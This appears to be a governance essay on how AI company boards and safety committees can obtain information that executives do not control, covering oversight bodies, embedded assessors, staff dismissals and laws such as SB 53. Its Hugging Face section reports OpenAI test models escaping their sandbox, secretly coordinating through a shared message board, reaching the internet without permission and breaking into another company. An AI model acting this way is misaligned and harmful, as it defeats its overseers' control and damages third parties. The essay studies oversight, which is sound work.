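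Anthropic's threshold for dramatic acceleration concerns the pace of research, so it covers models the company never sells. The difficulty for a trustee is getting the full figures. A trustee who read only the public version of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report would have known less about the speed-up than METR, which had read the private version. Trustees, like the public, could learn more from the filing for the share sale in November.

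Google DeepMind belongs to Alphabet, whose board also oversees search, advertising and driverless taxi businesses. Under Google DeepMind's safety framework, internal councils of executives, such as the AGI Safety Council led by co-founder Shane Legg, review what the company plans to do when a model approaches a dangerous capability. In September 2025 the company extended its safety reviews to large internal deployments of models that could automate AI research.

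These councils should get information much more easily than OpenAI's committee does. Legg can ask a researcher about a surprising result the same afternoon and will usually understand the answer. But the councils are made up of the people whose decisions a board would want to check. Their knowledge helps Alphabet's directors only if an executive decides to pass it on.

| | OpenAI's SSC | Anthropic's trust | Google DeepMind's councils |
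| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Who appoints the members? | The Foundation's board | The existing trustees | Management |
| What can it decide? | Safety measures, including halting a release | Who fills some of the board's seats | How to respond to dangerous capabilities |
| What must it be told? | Reports it requests; its chair also gets what the company's board gets | Certain major corporate actions; under the 2024 policy, also reports on models before deployment | Plans for models that approach a dangerous capability |
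| Is internal use covered? | Probably, as "development and deployment" | The acceleration threshold covers it | Yes, for large deployments of models that could automate research |
| Does it have independent staff? | None known publicly | Unclear | No |

### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI models being tested for hacking ability escaped from their isolated test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI (2026) says the model mainly responsible was a research prototype that it never intended to release. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee (SSC) would therefore never have learned of this model through its power over releases.

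According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), an AI agent left a message for other agents in shared software on 12 May, although they were supposed to work separately. In late May, a team at OpenAI noticed such messages and some forbidden internet access. On 5 July, the company opened a security incident after the software broke down, but the people in charge of the response did not know about the agents' message board or understand its significance. They fixed the problems they had found, and the tests resumed.

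The agents then got out again. Hugging Face announced a break-in on 16 July. OpenAI linked the break-in to its own models on 20 July and said so publicly the next day. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), the company's technical report showed that OpenAI had missed, and failed to act on, several warning signs.

The SSC knew by 21 July, because OpenAI wrote that day that it was "regularly briefing" the committee on new security controls. Regular briefings would be hard to fit into a day or two, so either they began before OpenAI understood what had happened, or the phrase described what OpenAI meant to do from then on. OpenAI has not published the date of the first briefing. Not For Private Gain also could not establish whether the committee knew about the earlier escapes.

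The committee presumably heard the news from management, since the company said it gave the briefings. Nothing public suggests that executives hid the May warning from the directors. If the leaders of the July response didn't know about the warning, their superiors probably didn't either. It seems to have been lost low in the company's hierarchy, like the researcher's result in the invented case, so more honest executives would not have helped. A member of the committee's own staff who read the safety teams' logs every week might have noticed it.

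It is also unclear what the committee did. A spokesperson told Fortune (2026) that the committee was overseeing OpenAI's review of the incident, and the company promised to discuss the results with the committee and the Safety Advisory Group. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI paused training for two weeks on models it meant to deploy and kept its largest planned training run on hold. OpenAI had restarted that run by the end of August, according to Not For Private Gain.

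Those pauses were a good test of the committee's authority over work inside the company because they slowed research, which a board worried about acceleration might want to do. No public account explains whether the committee ordered the pauses, approved them or only heard about them. OpenAI's long post of 26 August does not mention the committee. In it, OpenAI promises clearer rules on when staff must escalate a concern, which teams must respond and who can stop a run. The post also describes alerts that page researchers and security engineers. For the most severe alerts, they are expected to pause the activity if they cannot rule out a false alarm within 30 minutes. The post does not describe any point at which a director must be told.

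As of September, Kolter had not commented publicly on the recent incidents, and OpenAI had not answered a question about his views, according to *OpenAI додає до своєї ради директорів відомого борця зі штучним інтелектом* (Сизов, 2026), a Ukrainian report that draws on TechCrunch. The report describes the committee as having the final say on releases such as Astra, which came out at the start of that month. If so, the committee presumably allowed the release of the company's most capable product within seven weeks of the disclosure. It has not published its reasons, which may have been excellent.

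According to *OpenAI Report Card*, California's attorney general is investigating the incident, and in October the US Federal Trade Commission demanded documents on safety incidents from OpenAI and Anthropic. These inquiries may reveal more. The committee's minutes from May to July would show when its members first heard about the escapes.

### The Preparedness team

In August 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team at the end of July. The team assessed whether the company's models could cause a catastrophe and designed ways to prevent one, so much of the evidence for the committee's decisions would have come from it. *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (Constantin, 2026) relays the newspaper's report that senior staff in existing teams had taken over the work, with different people responsible for biological and cyber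 risks. The company reportedly described the change as streamlining before its share sale.

OpenAI denied the Financial Times report. "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team," a spokesperson said, adding that research leaders for cybersecurity, for biological and chemical risks, and for AI self-improvement all reported to Saachi Jain, the head of safety. The newspaper did not withdraw its report. They may be describing the same arrangement but disagreeing about whether a team whose work is divided this way still exists.

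They agree on more than the headlines suggest, but critics disagree about when the change happened. *OpenAI Report Card* places it right before the Hugging Face break-in, which would make the change a possible cause. The Financial Times places it after the break-in, and that date is probably more reliable because the report card relies on other people's accounts.

Nothing public shows whether the SSC approved the change, heard about it beforehand or learned of it from news reports. Its mandate covers the company's "safety and security processes and practices", which surely include who assesses catastrophic risks. Whether the committee had to approve the change depends on the unpublished contract. OpenAI must notify the attorneys general before it materially changes the committee's authority, but the memorandum contains no similar rule about the teams that supply the committee's evidence,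 so executives could change what the committee learns without changing its powers.

The new arrangement could be better or worse than the old one for overseeing internal acceleration. A named leader for AI self-improvement gives the committee an obvious person to ask. But Constantin warns that no single team now has a complete view, and a model's sudden improvement at hacking may be an early sign that it has also become better at research. Jain could combine the teams' findings, but then the committee would depend heavily on one executive's summary. Its members could guard against that by asking each of the three leaders for their latest written assessment and comparing these with what the leadership sends them.

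## Sources of information that executives do not control

A director can read everything executives send her, ask good questions about it and still not learn what they left out. For that she needs an independent channel, a route by which information reaches the board without executives choosing its content. Few channels are completely independent, because the company pays for nearly everything that happens inside it. Four questions show how much control executives have over a channel:

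- Who appoints and pays the people who supply the information?
- Who decides what they look at?
- To whom do they report?
- Can executives end the arrangement?

Ordinary board papers do badly on all four criteria. Sutskever's 2023 memo did better on the third because it went only to the outside directors, but two executives had chosen its contents. A channel can also be independent but irrelevant. For example, a company's financial auditors answer to its directors, but nobody asks them to report on how fast the researchers are working.

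### Data, an ombudsperson and conversations with staff

Sharpe wants directors to be able to look up company data themselves at any time of year. Suitable data would include sales reports, customer complaints, budgets and reviews of mid-level executives. Teams produce these as part of their normal work, so nobody has selected them to suit the board. In 2007 only 10% of directors could look up company information through an online portal.

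At an AI company, the equivalent would be read-only access to the system where researchers record test results. A director of the invented company could have looked up the six-out-of-ten result there without waiting for the board paper.

Such a feed shows only what staff record in the systems it covers. If a researcher posts a result in a chat channel instead, the director won't see it. Executives also decide which systems to open, and staff who know that directors are reading may run their early tests elsewhere. Executives could also close the feed, though the director would notice.

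Sharpe also suggests an internal information gatherer, such as a corporate ombudsperson. Many companies already have an ombudsperson for compliance, who often reports to the chief executive. Sharpe argues that one who gathers information for the board should report directly to it. Employees at any level could then raise a concern with a colleague who knows the company and has no duty to tell their managers.

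An ombudsperson is better suited to reports of acceleration than a whistleblower hotline, because a researcher could mention a surprising result without accusing anybody. The ombudsperson could also ask every team each quarter what had surprised them. Sharpe concedes that staff may see an ombudsperson as a spy for senior management. Whether staff trusted the ombudsperson would probably depend on what happened to the first few people who spoke up.

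Sharpe's simplest remedy is to let directors talk to anyone they like. Directors told two management scholars, Colin Carter and Jay Lorsch, that they learn more about the business in casual conversation, often over meals or on trips, than in board meetings. OpenAI's directors heard about the GPT-4 test in India this way.

Chance meetings are an unreliable way to learn about a particular result. Suppose 5% of a company's researchers know about it. A director who has lunch with ten researchers chosen at random has about a 40% chance of meeting one who knows, or about 64% with twenty, and that person must also think the result is worth mentioning. Asking to meet the people who run the tests would work much better. The director should also choose whom to meet, because a head of research would probably suggest enthusiasts.

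### Internal auditors and the Sarbanes-Oxley Act

Jonas Schuett, a researcher in AI governance, argued in 2023 that leading AI developers need an internal audit function. Internal auditors are employees who check whether the company's risk management works. They are independent of senior management and report to the board, usually through its audit committee. Schuett thinks they could find weak practices, give directors a more accurate picture of the risks and act as a contact point for whistleblowers.

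An internal auditor could check whether the company had tested every unreleased model and whether the figures in the board paper matched the test records, without having to measure research speed herself. At Wells Fargo, such a comparison would have shown that the 230 dismissals reported to the Risk Committee were a small part of the total the bank itself had counted.

The best-known success of internal auditors came at the telephone company WorldCom in 2002. A team led by Cynthia Cooper found about $3.8 billion of ordinary costs that the company had recorded as investments, which inflated its profits. Scott Sullivan, the chief financial officer, asked her to postpone the audit. Cooper went to the chairman of the board's audit committee, and within two weeks the board had dismissed Sullivan. Her access to the committee was decisive because she reported largely to Sullivan in her daily work.

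AI companies would struggle to staff such a team. People who understand large training runs can usually earn more by working on them, and an auditor who doesn't understand them may approve a careful test of the wrong thing. Directors may also take a clean audit of the company's procedures to mean that the risk itself is low.

The accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom led Congress to pass the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in 2002. Section 301 makes a listed company's audit committee, whose members must be independent directors, directly responsible for appointing, paying and overseeing the company's outside auditors. The auditors report to the committee, which also settles their disagreements with management. The committee can hire its own lawyers and other advisers, and the company must provide the funding the committee considers appropriate.

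The committee must also set up a way for employees to raise accounting concerns confidentially and anonymously. Under Section 204, the accountants have to tell the committee about alternative accounting treatments they have discussed with management and say which they prefer.

A safety committee could use the same arrangement to assess internal acceleration. It would choose the assessor, write the questions and receive the report before executives could edit it. A similar rule on alternatives would be especially useful, because the assessor would have to show the committee the whole range of estimates, and executives could not simply pick the lowest.

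The analogy is weaker in other respects. Accountants have detailed standards for recognising revenue, but there are no agreed standards for measuring how much AI speeds up research. There are also far fewer assessors to choose from. METR, one of the few with relevant experience, takes no payment for its assessments, according to its *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*, although companies give it access and free use of their models. A committee couldn't pay METR for an assessment, but it could invite METR to do one and agree on the terms.

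Directors won't learn about acceleration through the act, because it covers accounting complaints, and a researcher's report that experiments are running twice as fast isn't one. A board could choose to extend the complaints procedure to safety and research, which would cost little more than an inbox that executives can't read and someone to answer it.

### The dismissal of three safety researchers

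OpenAI dismissed three members of its safety staff around the start of October 2026. Two of them, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni, had worked on OpenAI's investigation of the Hugging Face incident, and Korbak was the technical contact for METR, which was investigating independently. The third, Jasmine Wang, had helped lead its work on safety cases, which are structured arguments that a model is safe enough to train or use.

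OpenAI said that the safety researchers it fired had mishandled sensitive information. It told Fortune that it had found a pattern of misconduct with a number of policy violations (Forlini, 2026, *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*). Its public statement referred to "a thorough investigation" (CBS News, *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"*). OpenAI did not describe the violations, but it denied that the dismissals were about "safety concerns or speaking out" (Chan, 2026, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*).

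The three gave their own accounts in public posts and in their letter to the Safety and Security Committee (SSC) and two other oversight groups. Korbak wrote that the company told him, only orally, that the reason was how he had communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he added. Wang said the company told her the reason was that she had accessed an executive's email. According to Korbak and colleagues, she had received that access for recruiting and had asked for it to be removed, but the IT department failed to remove it. When she accidentally opened a sensitive message, she told the executive within minutes.

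Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to keep AI models monitorable, meaning people can still follow and check the models' reasoning. According to the letter, Balesni kept managers informed and removed sensitive details before sharing documents. All three denied leaking information about OpenAI's Astra model to the news site The Information.

These accounts are partly compatible. OpenAI could have found real breaches of its rules by people who sincerely thought they were doing their jobs, especially since the letter says the company was still working out its policies during the Hugging Face investigation. The researchers have an obvious interest in making the breaches sound small, and OpenAI has one in keeping its reasons vague, though an employer may also have good legal grounds for saying little about former staff. The accounts conflict most clearly over Korbak, who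 says the company gave his contact with METR as the reason for his dismissal. OpenAI did not link the dismissals to METR when it spoke to Fortune.

Outsiders can't settle this, but the SSC probably could by asking for the investigation file and interviewing the head of safety. Korbak says the head of safety told him he had lost the company's trust.

Whoever is right, the case shows how easily executives can cut off information that reaches the board through staff. Korbak and colleagues write that Balesni had been discussing the monitorability work with board members and senior executives. At least some directors were therefore hearing directly from a researcher, and management ended that researcher's employment. The letter also mentions rumours about a shared "board-level memo", an allegation the three say nobody put to them. Staff who heard the rumours may now be wary of any document connected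 with the board.

The letter reached the SSC because its writers had already lost their jobs. Former employees can speak more freely, but they no longer see new results, so at the current pace of AI research their knowledge is out of date within months.

A small drop in each employee's willingness to speak can make a board much less likely to learn of an important result. Suppose twenty employees know about such a result, and each has a 10% chance of telling a director. The chance that at least one of them tells a director is about 88%. If a dismissal lowers each person's chance to 2%, that figure falls to about 33%. These numbers are invented, and colleagues influence each other, so the real effect could be larger or smaller.

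The letter mentions that 394 OpenAI staff had already spoken out by signing a petition called Pacing the Frontier. Signing with hundreds of colleagues is much safer than writing to a director alone, though, and the letter also reports that former colleagues are now afraid to speak.

Korbak and colleagues ask OpenAI to set out clearly how employees may work with outside safety organisations. Clear rules would also let the company punish real breaches without frightening other employees. A board could go further and require its safety committee to review any dismissal of a safety employee who has recently spoken to directors. Executives might object that employees could then protect their jobs by emailing a director. Limiting the review to a week and letting the company suspend the employee's access in the meantime would address most of that objection.

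### OpenAI's embedded assessors

AI companies don't pay outside evaluators' salaries, but they do control the evaluators' access. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it worked under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve its post about the results.

Most outside testing has also come too late to inform a board about internal acceleration. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that until recently evaluators often tested only the final version of a model, shortly before its release. By then, the company's researchers may have been using earlier versions for months. Apollo Research argues that such tests could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which began much earlier in development.

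For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, companies gave METR access to their most capable internal models and to unpublished information, including trends in the pace of progress. METR wrote a private report for each company, and each company approved what METR could disclose from the unpublished material. METR designed the exercise to be repeated at intervals whether or not anyone releases a model, which would suit a board worried about acceleration. However, a private report to the company helps directors only if someone passes it on to them or the terms name them as recipients.

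In September 2026, after the details of the Hugging Face incident came out, Altman promised independent evaluators "employee-like access". OpenAI then published principles for outside assessors. One principle is that there should be time to fix problems before findings are published (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*).

On 16 November OpenAI announced agreements with four embedded assessors, who are outside evaluators working inside the company with access to internal systems. Their subjects differ:

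- Apollo Research is looking for signs that models covertly work against their developers, in training, in tests and in internal use. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says that six of its staff will spend four months at OpenAI.
- METR is looking for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a kind of training that rewards a model for good results. A second assessment is to test OpenAI's monitoring systems.
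- Transluce is reviewing the tests with which OpenAI checks its models for deception, manipulation and similar faults.
- Goodfire is studying the internal workings of models during training.

None of them is about research speed. An assessor who reads thousands of records of agents at work may well notice that the agents are doing most of the research, but a board can't count on that. METR's study of Anthropic that autumn shows that outsiders can investigate research acceleration when a company lets them.

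Goodfire is the least independent of the four. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes OpenAI as saying that its own researchers are the main audience for Goodfire's findings, and thinks the arrangement looks much like contract work. He also relays a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for over $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down.

### What the assessors may see and say

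Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes an arrangement that gives Transluce staff access to a handful of models for six weeks from early December, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally. They can read the models' unedited reasoning, a selection of OpenAI's tests and many records of earlier runs. Transluce can ask for more, though OpenAI can refuse, and Transluce will publish its requests and OpenAI's refusals. It accepts no payment, but OpenAI covers the computing costs and provides devices and desks. OpenAI must approve each team member and can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest.

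Disputes about access or redactions go first to Transluce's contact at OpenAI, and then to executives and the board's Safety and Security Committee (SSC). Transluce can also take a concern directly to the SSC, so an executive who refuses access knows that directors may hear about it.

Transluce has editorial control over its public report, but OpenAI sees the report in advance and can ask Transluce to remove confidential information. Transluce is also not allowed to publish anything about models that OpenAI uses only internally, so the public report leaves out the models that matter most for acceleration. The SSC, however, will receive the complete, unredacted findings.

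That last term makes the Transluce pilot a real channel to the board. Directors will be able to compare what an outsider found with what executives have told them, including about an unreleased model. The announcement gives no delivery date, so the SSC should ask to receive the report on the same day management does. If executives get it a month earlier, the board will probably receive their explanation along with the findings.

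Apollo Research may not publish what it learns from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo Research can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo Research can say so and explain how that limits its conclusions. OpenAI may ask Apollo Research to redact confidential information, but not to redact a finding simply because it is unfavourable.

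The rule on confirmation has a reasonable purpose, since employees can be mistaken or exaggerate in casual conversation. But it could exclude the remarks a director would most like to hear, such as a researcher's estimate that the team now works three times as fast. It would be sensible to also let assessors pass such remarks to the SSC in confidence, marked as unconfirmed.

Critics found the programme much narrower than Altman had promised. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, who said that only two of the assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to employees. Apollo Research can speak freely only with staff whom OpenAI has approved in advance. If anyone else approaches its team, it has to involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation.

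Von Arx also complained that no assessor can read the company's internal Slack messages. This matters for acceleration because researchers often mention a surprising result to each other long before anyone writes a report. Korbak called the promise of employee-like access an "awkward overpromise" that OpenAI wanted to abandon quietly.

OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded assessments exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships. It told NPR that assessors can ask to speak to other employees and that it has a process for confirming what they learn informally. Mowshowitz agrees with the critics that the programme falls short of the promise, but is glad that OpenAI chose credible partners when it did not have to choose any. The dismissed researchers had feared that OpenAI might use their case to end its work with METR. It has not done so, although the access it gives is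 still far from an employee's.

Executives control most of this arrangement. They approved the assessors and the access, and they can decline to renew the arrangement after the six weeks. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026), published before the agreements, warned that such evaluations may achieve little if evaluators lack access or resources, or if their findings have little influence on decisions.

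The SSC could try to take over some of that control by using the Foundation's contractual right of access to appoint an outside expert to assess acceleration. The company might object and take the dispute to the Foundation's board, but any board would find it awkward to explain why it refused an expert the safety committee had asked for.

### What the law requires

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires large AI developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks, including risks from using their models internally. They must also send the state's emergency services office summaries of their assessments of internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule they choose. The law does not require a company to show these summaries to its board.

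The summaries that companies send to California could still help a director. She might not know the name of any internal test, but she knows that her company has sent a summary, and she can ask for it by name. If executives refuse, an inspection demand for that document is much easier to pursue than one for "everything about the new model". She could then ask for the underlying assessment, which may contain more.

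SB 53 also gives boards a direct source of information. A large developer must give its safety staff an anonymous way to report a serious danger or a violation of the law, and must share these reports and its responses with its officers and directors at least once a quarter. It does not have to share a report with an officer or director whom the report accuses. The law also forbids companies to retaliate against safety staff who report such matters to the authorities or to certain people inside the company.

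The hypothetical researcher could probably not use this route. The protections cover employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents, but the researcher's job is to improve models. The report must also concern a catastrophic risk, which the law ties to events such as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. A report that "our new model solved six out of ten research problems" doesn't obviously qualify. The law's list of protected disclosures also doesn't include conversations with an outside evaluator such as METR, so SB 53 would give little protection to someone in the position Korbak describes.

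SB 53 does not require independent audits. *OpenAI Report Card* reports that after the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI wrote to California's governor in favour of adding them, along with controls for shutting models down. An audit requirement would help a board most if the law also required the auditor to send its report to the directors.

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI models comes closest to describing a channel to the board. The code is voluntary, but companies can use it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Companies that follow it must assign oversight of serious risks to a board committee or another suitable independent body. Someone else, such as a head of internal audit, must assure that body that the company's risk assessments and safeguards are adequate. The code's list of capabilities to consider includes automating AI research.

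This is roughly the structure Schuett recommended, but the code does not require the board to appoint the head of audit or set their salary, and a company can satisfy much of it by giving existing managers new responsibilities. The AI Act also mainly concerns models that companies place on the European market, so it is less clear how far the code applies to a model that stays inside the company.

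A more intrusive proposal, the SAFE AI Act, is a discussion draft in the US Congress. It would place government evaluators inside AI companies and let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) in Transformer, an AI policy publication. Executives could not choose or dismiss these evaluators. But the evaluators would work for the government, and directors would learn their findings only if the final law provided for it or the evaluators shared them.

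Even so, a limit on growth would force companies to measure growth, and directors could then ask for the measurements. The draft is far from becoming law, and most of its measures would not start until 18 months after that.

### Leaks, weakened executives and too much data

More channels to the board do add some risk of leaks, as executives will point out, and an account of how a company trained its best model would be very valuable to a competitor. But several hundred researchers may already know about an important result, and five directors and an assistant add little to that number. The board also needs to know only the results and rates of progress, not how the models were trained. Directors can read the most sensitive material on company devices at the office, as OpenAI's assessors do. A director with ties to a competitor should probably not see that material.

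One limit of directors talking with staff, according to Sharpe, is that it can undermine the chief executive. If researchers could appeal to a director whenever they lost an argument about chips, the head of research could hardly run the department. Directors can reduce this problem by listening to staff without giving them instructions, and by telling the chief executive that they routinely have these conversations.

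A harder version of this objection comes from Adams and Ferreira's model. If directors had an independent channel, the chief executive might volunteer less, including advice about what the figures mean, though silence would also become riskier for him. Which effect is stronger probably depends on the chief executive, but a board that learns about acceleration only when he chooses to mention it has little to lose.

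Too much data is the most practical of the three problems. Suppose a company runs 40 tests a week and gives directors access to all the results. By the next quarterly meeting, 520 have accumulated, and a director with ten minutes has little more than a second for each.

The board could have someone read the data on its behalf, such as an ombudsperson, an internal auditor or a member of the safety committee's own staff. That person would also filter the information and could misjudge what matters, but she would have an important advantage over the executives because she would not be reporting on her own work. The board could also give her a list of events to report whether or not she thinks they matter.

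Several imperfect channels can be more useful to a board than one good one. If a data feed, an ombudsperson and an embedded assessor each independently had a 40% chance of bringing a given result to the board within a quarter, the chance that at least one would do so would be about 78%. But if all three rely on the same test records, and the team hasn't recorded the result, they will all miss it.

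| Channel | Who appoints and pays? | Who sets the scope? | Who receives the information? | Can executives end it? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Direct data feed | Executives employ the staff who enter the data | Executives, by choosing which systems to open | Directors | Yes, but directors would notice |
| Ombudsperson, as Sharpe proposes | Ideally the board | Staff who raise concerns, and the board | Directors | Not if the board controls the post |
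| Staff who talk to directors | Executives | The employee and the director | Directors | Yes, by dismissing the employee |
| Internal audit | Best if the board does; executives often set the budget | The board or its audit committee | Directors | Not without the board, if it controls the post |
| Assessor hired on the Sarbanes-Oxley model | Safety committee, with company money | Safety committee | Safety committee | No |
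| Six-week pilot on alignment tests at OpenAI | The assessor pays its own staff; OpenAI approves them | Both agree on it; OpenAI decides on further access | The SSC in full; the public with redactions | They can decline to renew it |
| SB 53 summaries of internal use | The company | The company, within the law | The state | No |
| SB 53 anonymous reports | The company runs the process | Safety staff, within the law's definition of danger | Officers and directors, every quarter | No, but they may influence how it works |
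| Assurance under the EU code | The company; the code doesn't say who within it | The company, following the code | The board or another independent body | Yes, if the company leaves the code |
| Evaluators under the draft SAFE AI Act | The government | The government | The government | No |
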